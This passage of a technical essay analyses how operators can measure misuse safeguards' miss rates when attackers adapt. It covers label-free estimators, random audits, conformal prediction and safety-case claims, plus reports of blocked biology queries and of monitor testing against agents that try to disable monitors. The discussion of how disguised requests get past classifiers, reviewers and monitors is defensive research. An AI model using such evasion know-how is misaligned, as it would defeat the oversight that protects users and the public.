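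Piet and colleagues' dataset has a related gap, because its jailbreaks come mostly from public websites and people with valuable private jailbreaks have good reason not to post them.

A partial remedy is to look at what earlier defences missed. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) evaluated detectors that classify programs by their behaviour, using only samples that came from real computers and had got past earlier checks. These samples are closer to the cases that matter, but someone must still determine which are malicious. Labelling a random sample of requests would avoid the selection altogether.

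### The many and the few

Even if most misusers only copy prompts, their requests could still change abruptly when someone writes a better prompt to copy. Suppose 600 of the running example's 1,000 weekly misuse requests use the same popular jailbreak. If one skilled person posts a replacement that always gets past the safeguard, the miss rate could jump from 10% to 64% as soon as the others switch, even though only one person has adapted. Votes on a jailbreak website speed this up by directing people to prompts that work.

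Copying does help the operator, because a public jailbreak is easy to find and add to the training data. Slow, natural-looking drift is most plausible when no new jailbreak spreads faster than the operator can respond. Piet and colleagues' results suggest that this was often true in 2023, at least for the public jailbreaks they studied.

An estimate of a safeguard's miss rate can also be accurate for most misuse requests and still fail to account for most of the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 misuse requests a week. People who copy prompts send 980 of them, and the safeguard misses 5% of these, or 49. Skilled people who adapt send the other 20, and it misses 90% of those, or 18. The true miss rate is then 6.7%. An estimator that was right about the first group and assumed the same miss rate for the second would predict 5%. That error of 1.7 points would count as a good result on most natural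 shifts.

Now suppose each request from the skilled group does 100 times as much harm as one from the others. With $h_i$ for the harm that request $i$ would do, and $m_i$ equal to 1 if the safeguard misses it and 0 if not, the share of potential harm that gets through is

$$\frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sum_i h_i} = \frac{49 \times 1 + 18 \times 100}{980 \times 1 + 20 \times 100} = \frac{1{,}849}{2{,}980} \approx 62\%.$$

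The weight of 100 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If all requests did equal harm, the share would be 6.7%, the same as the ordinary miss rate. Roughly equal weights may be fair for nuisance misuse such as low-quality spam, and an estimate for typical misusers could be useful there. When a single success could do great damage, the skilled minority matters most. The operator could try to estimate that group's miss rate separately, but in this example its misses are 18 requests in a million, and they come from the people with the strongest reasons to look like everyone else.

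## What can be guaranteed if the adversary is bounded or some requests are labelled?

An operator can get a guarantee about misuse traffic either by assuming a limit on what attackers can do or by labelling some of the traffic. If the operator assumes a limit, they can calculate the worst case from source data alone, but the guarantee fails if attackers exceed that limit. A guarantee based on labels from a random sample doesn't depend on this assumption. With a few thousand labels, the operator can detect a large failure of the safeguard, but not a small one.

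### Attackers who can only re-weight known attacks

Suppose that attackers can't invent anything new. They can send more of some misuse requests that already appear in the source and fewer of others, but no request can become more than $1/a$ times as common, as a share of all misuse. If the safeguard's miss rate on the source is $m$, then

$$\text{worst miss rate} = \min\left(\frac{m}{a},\, 1\right).$$

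In the worst case, attackers replace requests that the safeguard catches with requests that it misses. A miss rate of 10% can then rise to 20% if $a = 0.5$. If $a = 0.1$, any request can become up to ten times as common, so the miss rate can rise from 10% to 100%.

This calculation doesn't use the new traffic, so attackers can't distort it by imitating benign users. They can invalidate it only by exceeding the limit.

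Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study the same problem for groups of people. They ask how badly a model can perform on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $a$ of the data, which is equivalent to capping the weights at $1/a$. Let $Z$ be the attributes that define the subpopulations, and $\mu(Z)$ the model's average loss for people with those attributes. The worst case is

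$$W_a = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a q_{1-t}(\mu)\, dt,$$

where $q_{1-t}(\mu)$ is the value that $\mu(Z)$ exceeds in a fraction $t$ of cases. This is the average loss over the worst fraction $a$ of the data. In finance it is called *conditional value at risk*.

The result depends on how finely $Z$ divides the data. Suppose the source contains five equally common types of attack, with miss rates of 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%, for an average of 10%. Attackers might control only the mix of types, or they might also pick out the individual requests that got through.

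| $a$ | Largest increase in any share | Worst miss rate if attackers choose types | Worst miss rate if they choose individual requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 17% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 30% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 30% | 100% |

The last column is more realistic for jailbreaks, because people pass on the particular prompts that worked for them.

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, consider an adversary who controls only how common each class is. A standard ImageNet network misclassifies about 24% of photographs overall but about 80% in some classes, so this adversary could raise the error rate to about 80% by showing it only those classes. If no class can make up more than $1/k$ of the traffic, the worst error rate is the average over the $k$ worst classes. Distributionally robust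 optimisation trains a model to do well on the worst distribution in some set, which in this paper is all the class mixes within a chosen KL divergence of the source. Evaluating an existing model against such a set is easier because it requires no training.

The hard part is choosing $a$. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of a group that the operator cares about. In their data on blood thinner doses, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of patients, so they set $a$ to 5%. They also suggest starting with the largest acceptable loss and finding the smallest $a$ that keeps the worst case below it. They call this value of $a$ a certificate of robustness. If the operator can accept a miss rate of 40%, a safeguard that misses 10% on the source has a certificate of 0.25. Its miss rate stays within the limit as long as no known attack becomes more than four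 times as common.

But nothing keeps attackers within a factor of four. A prompt that makes up 1% of misuse one month can make up 60% the next if it becomes popular, a factor of 60. An entirely new attack had zero share of the source, so no value of $a$ covers it. The calculation is useful as a stress test on known attacks, but it doesn't bound the miss rate in real traffic.

### Attackers who can only make small changes

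Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a guarantee that covers new inputs, provided they are close to old ones. They measure a shift by its *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average change to the inputs that would turn the source distribution into the target distribution. Because only the average is limited, an attacker can change some images more by leaving others alone, such as those the model already gets wrong or those that would need a very large change to be misclassified.

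Their method adds random noise to each input before the model classifies it. Once two similar inputs are noisy, they are hard to tell apart, so the model has to get both right about equally often. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any shift with a Wasserstein distance of at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\big|\text{accuracy}_s - \text{accuracy}_t\big| \;\le\; \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

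where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. If the average change is a quarter of $\sigma$, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. If it is half of $\sigma$, the limit is 20 points, and if it equals $\sigma$, 38 points. More noise therefore gives a smaller maximum drop, but it usually also lowers the accuracy that the model starts from.

The guarantee holds for every attack within the budget, including ones not yet devised. Kumar and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images with an attacker who altered only the images that needed small changes. The noisy model's guaranteed accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under this attack.

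A similar limit is hard to justify for misuse requests. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice is small by any reasonable measure. But in text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit more sophisticated shifts.

Changes in intent are an even bigger problem. The proof requires labels to stay the same, so it treats a benign input and a misuse input as infinitely far apart, even if their text is identical. No finite $\varepsilon$ therefore covers the case where a burglar asks the locksmith's question. An operator could avoid this by comparing only last month's misuse with this month's, but would have to identify this month's misuse to check that the distance is small. The guarantee also applies only to the model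 with added noise, not to the original.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the operator picks requests at random and has people label them. The audit's validity comes from this random choice, so it doesn't need the assumption about the true labels that Rosenfeld and Garg's upper bound depends on, or the limit on the shift that the guarantees above depend on. Even attackers who know the method, the sample size and every weakness of the safeguard can't keep their requests out of the sample if the operator draws it after the requests arrive.

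The arithmetic is simple when the audit finds nothing. If a share $p$ of the unflagged requests are misuse, the chance that $n$ random ones include none is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

This equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if reviewers label 3,000 unflagged requests and find no misuse, the operator can be 95% confident that misuse makes up at most about 0.1% of unflagged requests.

An audit of 3,000 requests is enough to catch the failure that the label-shift estimator did not detect, in which weekly misses rose from 100 to 2,100. At 2,100 misses per million requests, the audit should find 6.3 misses on average, and the chance of finding none is 0.2%.

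Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In an ordinary week with 100 misses, an audit finds 0.3 of them on average, and 74% of audits find none. After an audit that finds none, the upper limit of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 misses a week. If the safeguard caught 900 misuse requests that week, its miss rate could be as high as 53%.

A tighter limit takes many more labels. With 100,000 labels, an operator would expect to find about ten misses in an ordinary week. Finding exactly ten would put the upper limit at about 170 misses, for a miss rate of at most 16%. At a minute per request, the labelling would take more than 40 people a full working week. The operator could spread the work over eight months at 3,000 labels a week, but the result would limit only the average miss rate over those months. The rate in the last month may be higher if attackers have learned something new.

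#### Looking where misuse seems likely

Operators can concentrate an audit on suspicious requests without biasing the estimate if they give every request some chance of selection and weight each miss they find by the inverse of its chance. A miss that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten misses, and one that had a 1% chance counts as 100.

Suppose that half of the 100 weekly misses are among the 1% of unflagged requests with the highest scores. The operator labels 1,500 requests from this group and 1,500 from the rest. The first sample should contain about 7.5 misses, enough for a fair estimate for that group. But if the second sample contains none, the upper limit for the rest is 0.2%, or nearly 2,000 misses, which is twice the limit from a simple audit of 3,000 requests. Concentrating on suspicious requests therefore improves the estimate of clumsy misuse but weakens the guarantee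 against misuse that looks benign.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a method that obtains labels for some of the inputs in a stream. Choosing which inputs to label may help if the stream has structure the method can exploit, but against the worst possible stream it can't improve on labelling inputs at random at a fixed rate.

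#### How audits fail

The calculations assume that reviewers recognise all the misuse they see. If they recognise only a third of it, the audit is expected to find 2.1 of the 2,100 misses instead of 6.3, and the chance of a clean audit rises from 0.2% to about 12%. The upper limit after a clean audit triples to 0.3%. A disguise good enough to pass the safeguard may well fool a tired reviewer too, and no reviewer can reliably label the question about locks from its text alone.

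An operator can test reviewers by secretly adding known misuse to the sample, but this measures only how well they recognise known misuse. Reviewers can also mistake benign requests for misuse. If they do so for one benign request in 1,000, they produce three false finds per 3,000 requests, ten times the 0.3 real ones in an ordinary week.

Audits also fail when attackers can predict which requests the operator will never check. An operator might sample only on weekdays, read only the first message of each conversation, or exempt some customers for privacy reasons. An audit provides no information about traffic that can never be sampled, and attackers who discover which traffic that is can hide their requests in it.

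Some harm is too rare for a usual-sized audit to find reliably. The skilled attackers in the earlier example got 18 requests a week past the safeguard. An audit of 3,000 requests has about a 5% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the operator would need about 166,000 labels, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the harmful request.

### Correcting an estimate with random labels

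An operator who has both a label-free estimator and a small random audit can combine them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how. Let $f(x)$ be the estimator's prediction for one request, such as the probability that the safeguard is wrong about it, and let $Y$ be 1 if the safeguard really is wrong and 0 if not. With $N$ unlabelled requests $\tilde{X}_i$ and $n$ randomly chosen labelled ones $X_i$, the combined estimate is

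$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary label-free estimate. The second is the estimator's average mistake on the audited requests, which the formula subtracts. If an attack makes the estimator too optimistic about the whole traffic, it is also too optimistic about a random sample of that traffic, and the labels reveal by how much. The 95% confidence interval is

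$$\hat{\theta} \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the estimator's mistakes and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its predictions. With a great deal of unlabelled traffic, the second fraction is negligible, and the width depends on how good the individual predictions are.

For example, suppose an estimator marks 18% of a million inputs as probable errors, and the operator labels a random 1,000. In an ordinary week, the model is wrong on 18%, and most of the marks are correct. Then an attack adds errors on another 8% of inputs, none of which the estimator marks. The last row shows a case where the attack also makes most of the estimator's marks wrong.

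| | True error rate | Label-free estimate | Average combined estimate | Margin, combined | Margin, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 18% | 18% | 18% | ±1.5 points | ±2.4 points |
| Attack adds unmarked errors | 26% | 18% | 26% | ±2.3 points | ±2.7 points |
| Most marks wrong too | 26% | 18% | 26% | ±3.8 points | ±2.7 points |

The attack widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. In the last row, the operator would have done better to use the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by automatically choosing how much weight to give the predictions, from none to full.

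Good predictions can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of galaxies that volunteers had already labelled. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with the combined method and 449 with labels alone. For a question about income and health insurance, the reduction was much smaller, from 6,653 labels to 5,569. When they treated the predictions as true labels, the resulting intervals for the galaxies missed the correct answer.

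The method requires the labelled requests to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, which a random audit of current traffic ensures but last year's labels don't. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to labelled data from an earlier distribution, but only under covariate shift or label shift, so the extension again relies on assumptions that attackers can break. The operator also can't use the same audit labels to both train the estimator and correct it. Finally, the method needs a prediction for each request, so it doesn't work with estimators such as Projection Norm that produce only one number for the whole dataset.

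It also doesn't help much with rare misuse. Suppose an estimator gives every unflagged request the same 0.01% chance of being misuse, and an audit of 3,000 finds no misuse. The combined estimate is then zero, with a margin of zero, although by the simple calculation above, the rate could be as high as 0.1%. The interval is wrong because it relies on a normal approximation, which breaks down when the audit finds few or no cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues give versions that avoid the approximation, but their intervals are generally wider.

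### Adjusting the model as labels arrive

Audits measure an error rate, whereas *conformal prediction* adjusts a model's outputs to reach an error rate the operator chooses. The model returns a set of plausible labels, and an error means that the true label isn't in the set. A safeguard might return "benign", "misuse" or both, and the operator could send requests that get both labels to a reviewer. Ordinary conformal methods set the threshold for plausibility once, using labelled data, and assume that new data resemble the labelled data.

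Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption by changing the threshold after every prediction. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the current setting, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

An error lowers the setting, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises it slightly and makes them smaller. After $T$ predictions,

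$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With a target error rate of 10%, a setting that starts at 10%, and a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, the average error rate is within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even if an adversary sees each prediction set before choosing the next input. If errors accumulate, the setting falls below zero and the method returns every possible label, so it can't be wrong.

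Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept its error rate near the target. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods and a method that adapts when the size of the shift changes.

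Even a useless method could meet this guarantee. If it returned every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time, its error rate would be 10%. Attackers could also force a safeguard to answer "both" so often that reviewers couldn't keep up. The guarantee covers only the overall error rate, not the miss rate. To control the miss rate, the operator would have to run the method on misuse alone, which requires knowing which requests are misuse.

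#### When labels are late, missing or wrong

The method of Gibbs and Candès needs the true label after every prediction. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) shows that if every label arrives within $d_{\max}$ predictions, the delay adds at most $(d_{\max}+1)/T$ to the gap between the target and the average error rate over $T$ predictions. Over a million predictions, a maximum delay of 10,000 adds at most about one percentage point.

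They also consider an operator who can follow only $K$ pending cases at a time, such as a hospital with limited capacity for follow-up. Their method randomly chooses which cases to follow and gives more weight to the results it receives. The gap then shrinks in proportion to $(d_{\max}/T)^{K/(K+1)}$. The guarantee assumes that each case's label will eventually arrive if the operator keeps following it, which is true of most loans and many frauds but often not of chatbot misuse.

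In that situation the operator has to pay for labels, and Skalse and colleagues designed their method for this. For each input, the method either returns a set of possible labels or obtains the true label, and it selects the inputs to label at random. Over a million inputs, it obtains about 10,000 labels. With 32 possible thresholds to choose from, the expected share of inputs for which it returns a set containing the true label is at most 4.7 percentage points below a level the operator chose.

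They tested the method on language-model prompts, using a small classifier that sorts them into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier had been trained only on plainly worded prompts. Its accuracy was 78.5% on plainly worded prompts and 59.1% on adversarially rewritten ones. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method stayed above its guaranteed level on both by returning larger sets of categories. In one test on the rewritten prompts, the sets contained an average of three of the 14 categories and included the right one about 72% of the time.

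The proof holds even if the adversary knows the classifier and the whole method, but it assumes the adversary fixes the entire stream in advance and can't react to what the method does. People who misuse a service do react. A random audit of last week's traffic doesn't need this assumption, because the traffic is already fixed when the operator draws the sample, however attackers chose it. But the audit measures performance on past traffic, whereas the conformal method's guarantee covers future predictions.

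A method can also learn only from labels that become available without extra labelling. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies adversarial streams in which the method receives the true label only when its prediction set contains it. A safeguard's operator is in a similar position if reviewers read only flagged requests.

Wrong labels do more damage than late ones. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) count the false reports of error and of success that the method receives. If both kinds are equally common, their effects on the average largely cancel, but an imbalance pushes the real error rate away from the target. One of their remedies is to ignore reports that must be false, such as a report of an error when the prediction set contained every label.

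Errors in misuse labels are likely to be unbalanced, because reviewers overlook disguised misuse more often than they mistake harmless requests for misuse. Suppose an operator runs an adaptive method that targets a 10% miss rate on misuse requests, but only a third of the misses are recorded. The method then adjusts the safeguard until the recorded miss rate is 10%, which makes the true rate 30%.

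## Which claims in a safety argument can the estimates support?

Label-free estimates can support claims about benign use, justify an investigation, and help set a lower limit on attempted misuse. They can't show that a safeguard's overall miss rate is low, which is the claim a developer would most like to make.

### Where an estimate enters a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The definition comes from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies it to AI misuse. AI developers are only beginning to work this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes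 safety cases as an aspirational "north star".

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. Their main claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold. To support it, paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer measures how long this takes. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that someone succeeds in causing large-scale harm after time $t$ with an unprotected assistant, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ the chance with a protected one. If that person makes $Q$ requests a day, and getting $r$ requests past the safeguards takes an extra time $E(r)$, then

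$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

For example, someone who makes five requests a day needs 60 days to make 300 requests. If evading the safeguards adds 240 days, they need 300 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. The argument therefore depends on how long evasion takes, not on a miss rate.

After deployment, the testers keep looking for new ways past the safeguards, and the developer promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their illustrative settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so the developer has about two months to notice the problem and one to fix it.

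An estimate from live traffic could also alert the developer, but only if the disguises are poor enough. The earlier test on the number of flags would take six weeks if the safeguard flagged 5% of the disguised requests, which is soon enough, but 3.5 years if it flagged 1%, which is too late.

Engineers of autonomous systems already use measurements to check for violations of a safety case's claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard UL 4600 requires indicators for this purpose during operation. Label-free estimates suit this role fairly well, because a change in an estimate can cast doubt on a claim even when a steady estimate does little to confirm it.

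The table gives the wording that the evidence can justify for each claim.

| Claim | Justified wording | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on benign use | "For users like those in our reference data, the error rate is about X% and the false-flag rate about Y%" | Benign traffic shifts naturally, and the reference data contain little misuse | A new group of users, a changed threshold or poisoned reference data |
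| An alarm | "Traffic has changed more than it usually does, and we are investigating" | Past weeks show how much ordinary traffic varies | So many false alarms that staff stop investigating |
| Silence | "The monitors were working and found no change of the kinds and sizes they detected in tests" | The monitors cover all the traffic, and the tests resemble real attacks | Good imitation, heavy dilution or a monitor that is off |
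| Lower limit on attempts | "We received at least about 900 misuse requests" | The false-flag rate is no higher than stated | A rise in false flags |
| Miss rate on known attacks | "The safeguard missed X% of this set of attacks, collected by this date" | The labels are correct, and nobody trained the safeguard on the set | Training on the set, or attackers who have moved on |
| Overall miss rate | No figure from label-free estimates alone. "A random audit puts it below X%" | Reviewers recognise misuse and can sample all the traffic | Disguises that fool reviewers, or traffic they can't sample |

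### Benign use and false refusals

The estimates best support claims about benign use, because attackers can't rewrite other people's requests. The estimators' record on natural shifts applies to these claims, so an operator can report an estimated accuracy along with the method's errors on similar shifts. Attackers who send few requests can barely change an average over all the traffic, unless the estimator learns from that traffic.

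When the false-refusal rate is about 0.1%, an error of even one percentage point is far too large, so it is better to count flags. False flags can't outnumber total flags, so if the safeguard flags 1,897 requests in a million and nearly all traffic is benign, the false-flag rate can't be above about 0.19%. This limit holds whatever the attackers do. Even if misuse made up 10% of traffic, the limit would rise only to 0.21%.

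A safeguard can have a low average false-flag rate and still block almost every request from one group of users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate biology users. If biologists sent one request in 10,000 and the safeguard blocked all of theirs, the overall false-flag rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. An operator should therefore report the rate separately for groups with unusual needs.

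Flags also don't include the model's own refusals. Developers usually measure refusals with test prompts. However, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's argument that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, including longer conversations.

### What an alarm justifies

Suppose a new attack begins in one week out of 50, and a monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of ordinary ones. Over 1,000 weeks, it raises 16 alarms in the 20 weeks with a new attack and 49 in the other 980, so only about one alarm in four coincides with a new attack.

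Those odds justify reading some requests, but not telling a regulator that the safeguard has failed. The size of the estimated change isn't much help either, because the estimators predicted only part of the drop in accuracy on photographs selected to fool a model.

An operator who takes drastic measures after every alarm will soon face pressure to ignore the alarms. Clymer and colleagues similarly worry that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Attackers might also set off alarms on purpose to exhaust the people who investigate them.

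### Why silence is weak evidence

How reassuring a quiet week should be depends on how likely the monitor was to detect an attack. In the earlier example, one week of flags had about a 20% chance of revealing 1,000 disguised requests, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose the operator thought there was a 10% chance that such an attack was under way. After a week without an alarm, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 8.6\%.$$

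If the imitation were perfect, the chance would still be 10%, however many quiet weeks went by.

This calculation assumes that the monitor is running. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring among the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so no flags reached a reviewer. Anthropic had rated the risk very low in February and has since revised the rating to low.

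Anthropic later had a language model scan every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from deliberate testing exercises. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reassurance depends on the scan's miss rate, and The Next Web mentions no check of unflagged transcripts. Even if a random sample of 3,000 exchanges had contained no misuse, there could still have been about 133,000 misuse exchanges overall.

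An operator can at least test for this kind of failure with little effort by regularly sending known misuse through every route into the system and confirming that the flags reach a log.

A lack of known cases can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) published case studies of misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This could be because those models had stronger safeguards, because their misuse was better disguised, or because people had used them for less time.

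### At least 900 attempts

A count of flags gives a lower limit on attempted misuse if the operator knows the false-flag rate. Let $F$ be the number of flags among $N$ requests, $f$ the false-flag rate and $A$ the number of misuse requests. Flags that aren't false must be misuse, and the safeguard can't catch more misuse than people send. In the earlier week with 1,897 flags per million requests and a false-flag rate of 0.1%,

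$$A \;\ge\; \frac{F - fN}{1 - f} = \frac{1{,}897 - 1{,}000}{0.999} \approx 898.$$

The actual number of misuse requests in that week was 3,000. The limit of about 900 is true but uninformative, because it is what the operator would infer if the safeguard caught everything. The same number of flags fits many other possibilities:

| If the catch rate is | Misuse requests | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 898 | 0 |
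| 90% | 998 | 100 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| 10% | about 9,100 | about 8,200 |
| 1% | about 100,000 | about 99,000 |

The limit is more useful when it rises. If weekly flags jumped to 5,000 with the same false-flag rate, the operator would know that people had sent at least 4,000 misuse requests. A flat or falling limit shows very little, because flags also drop when attackers learn to evade the safeguard.

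The false-flag rate also has to stay stable. Chance alone makes the number of false flags vary by about 32 a week, which lowers the limit to about 850 at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.12%, the limit would fall to about 700, and at 0.19% it would be zero. Developers sometimes change this rate deliberately, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than earlier models' classifiers, which makes them block more benign requests. An operator who kept using the old rate after such a change would count the extra false flags as misuse.

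Reviewing flags avoids this assumption. If reviewers read a random 500 of the 1,897 flags and found that 47% were misuse, the lower limit would be about 830 whatever the false-flag rate.

Who sent the requests also matters. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, 95% of the flagged transcripts came from its own teams or from testing exercises. 900 requests could also come from 900 people or from one person who kept trying. Clymer and colleagues count an "attempt" only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so an operator can't treat 900 requests as 900 attempts in their model.

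### Known attacks and the overall miss rate

The operator already has labels for a fixed set of known attacks and can count how many the safeguard misses. The result applies only to that safeguard, set of attacks and date. For example, when Piet and colleagues set the false-flag rate at 1%, an existing detector called PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in their dataset, while their own detector missed 2.0% without retraining.

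A system can also score well on known attacks because it has been fitted to them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe responses across the systems it tested rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the prompts included jailbreaks. It warns that developers may increasingly configure systems to refuse prompts with known jailbreak characteristics. Such a system would do well on the benchmark but might still answer the same harmful request when it comes with an unfamiliar jailbreak. To avoid fitting the safeguard too closely to the testers' methods, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example trains on the testers' prompts only as part of its routine patching of jailbreaks.

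A label-free estimator could help extend the test result by a few weeks if attacks drift as slowly as Piet and colleagues' jailbreaks did. The operator would have to state that assumption and set a date for repeating the test.

Estimates can support at most a conditional claim about the overall miss rate, such as "if misuse still looks as it did in March, the safeguard misses 10% of it". Such a claim is accurate but risky in a safety case, because attackers have a strong incentive to make the condition false and readers tend to remember only the number.

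Counts of detected jailbreaks don't establish whether safeguards work, because if the counts fall, people may be using fewer jailbreaks or hiding them better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's framework lists the prevalence of jailbreaks found through monitoring and reports as possible evidence that safeguards work, but objects that the framework provides no proof that its safeguards are sufficient.

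A developer can make a safety argument without the miss rate by using the time that evasion takes, as Clymer and colleagues do. Their argument covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They acknowledge that the argument is difficult to make when a small number of requests could cause significant harm, which is also when estimates from traffic are least useful.

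### Directing labels without replacing random audits

Estimates that are too weak to support a claim can still help reviewers find misuse. Suppose an operator can label 3,000 unflagged requests a week, and a monitor picks out 20,000 requests from new accounts as unusual. In the week with 2,100 misses, 1,000 are in this group. If reviewers label 1,000 requests from the group, they should find about 50 misses, compared with about two in 1,000 requests from all traffic. The operator can add the 50 examples to the safeguard's training data.

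The other 2,000 labels go to a random audit of all unflagged traffic. The audit should find about four misses, with a 1.5% chance of finding none. That chance would have been 0.2% if all 3,000 labels had gone to the audit, so the operator accepts a slightly higher risk of finding no misses in the audit in return for many more examples. If the monitor had picked the wrong group, the audit would still probably have found the problem.

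The operator should fix the size of the random audit in advance and keep to it even when the monitors raise no alarms. Otherwise, attackers who avoid triggering the monitors would also shrink the audit.

Under some arrangements, the developer cannot audit the traffic. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a monitoring system for businesses in which the customer's security team reviews flagged transcripts and Anthropic receives only metadata. The customer would have to run any random audit of that traffic.

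### A validation protocol in three stages

A developer should test an estimator under natural shifts, attacks on the model and attacks on the estimator before relying on it for any of these claims. The what-if analysis of Biggio and colleagues provides most of what these tests need. They describe the attacker's knowledge of the training data, the features, the decision rule and any feedback from the classifier. Their framework also lets the designer model ordinary drift separately from attacks.

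| | Natural shifts | Attacks on the model | Attacks on the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Labelled data from later months, new regions and new products | Harmful requests from testers | Harmful requests from testers |
| Testers' reward | No testers | Payment for each harmful answer | Payment only if the answer gets through and the estimate stays in its usual range |
| Testers' knowledge | No testers | The safeguard, but not the estimator | The safeguard and the estimator, with live estimates in some runs |
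| Budget to report | Number of labels | Hours, money and requests | Hours, money and requests |
| Main result | Error of each estimated rate | True and estimated miss rates as attacks get stronger | Hours needed to hide a given number of misses |

For natural shifts, the test data should be more recent than the training data, as in Biggio and colleagues' spam experiment, which used 10,000 emails for training and the next 10,000 for testing. The developer should also vary how common misuse is, because a change in class frequency alone made several estimators inaccurate on chest X-rays.

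When testers attack the model, they record the requests they send, so the developer knows the true miss rate without reviewing all the traffic. The developer then mixes these requests into benign traffic at a realistic rate, such as one in 1,000, so the test includes the effect of dilution.

Testers who attack the estimator need to know how it works, and some should see its output after every attempt. Real attackers would rarely get so much feedback, but varying what the testers know shows how much the estimator's reliability depends on secrecy. In a comparable exercise, Business Standard reports, OpenAI tested monitors of its own AI agents on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors.

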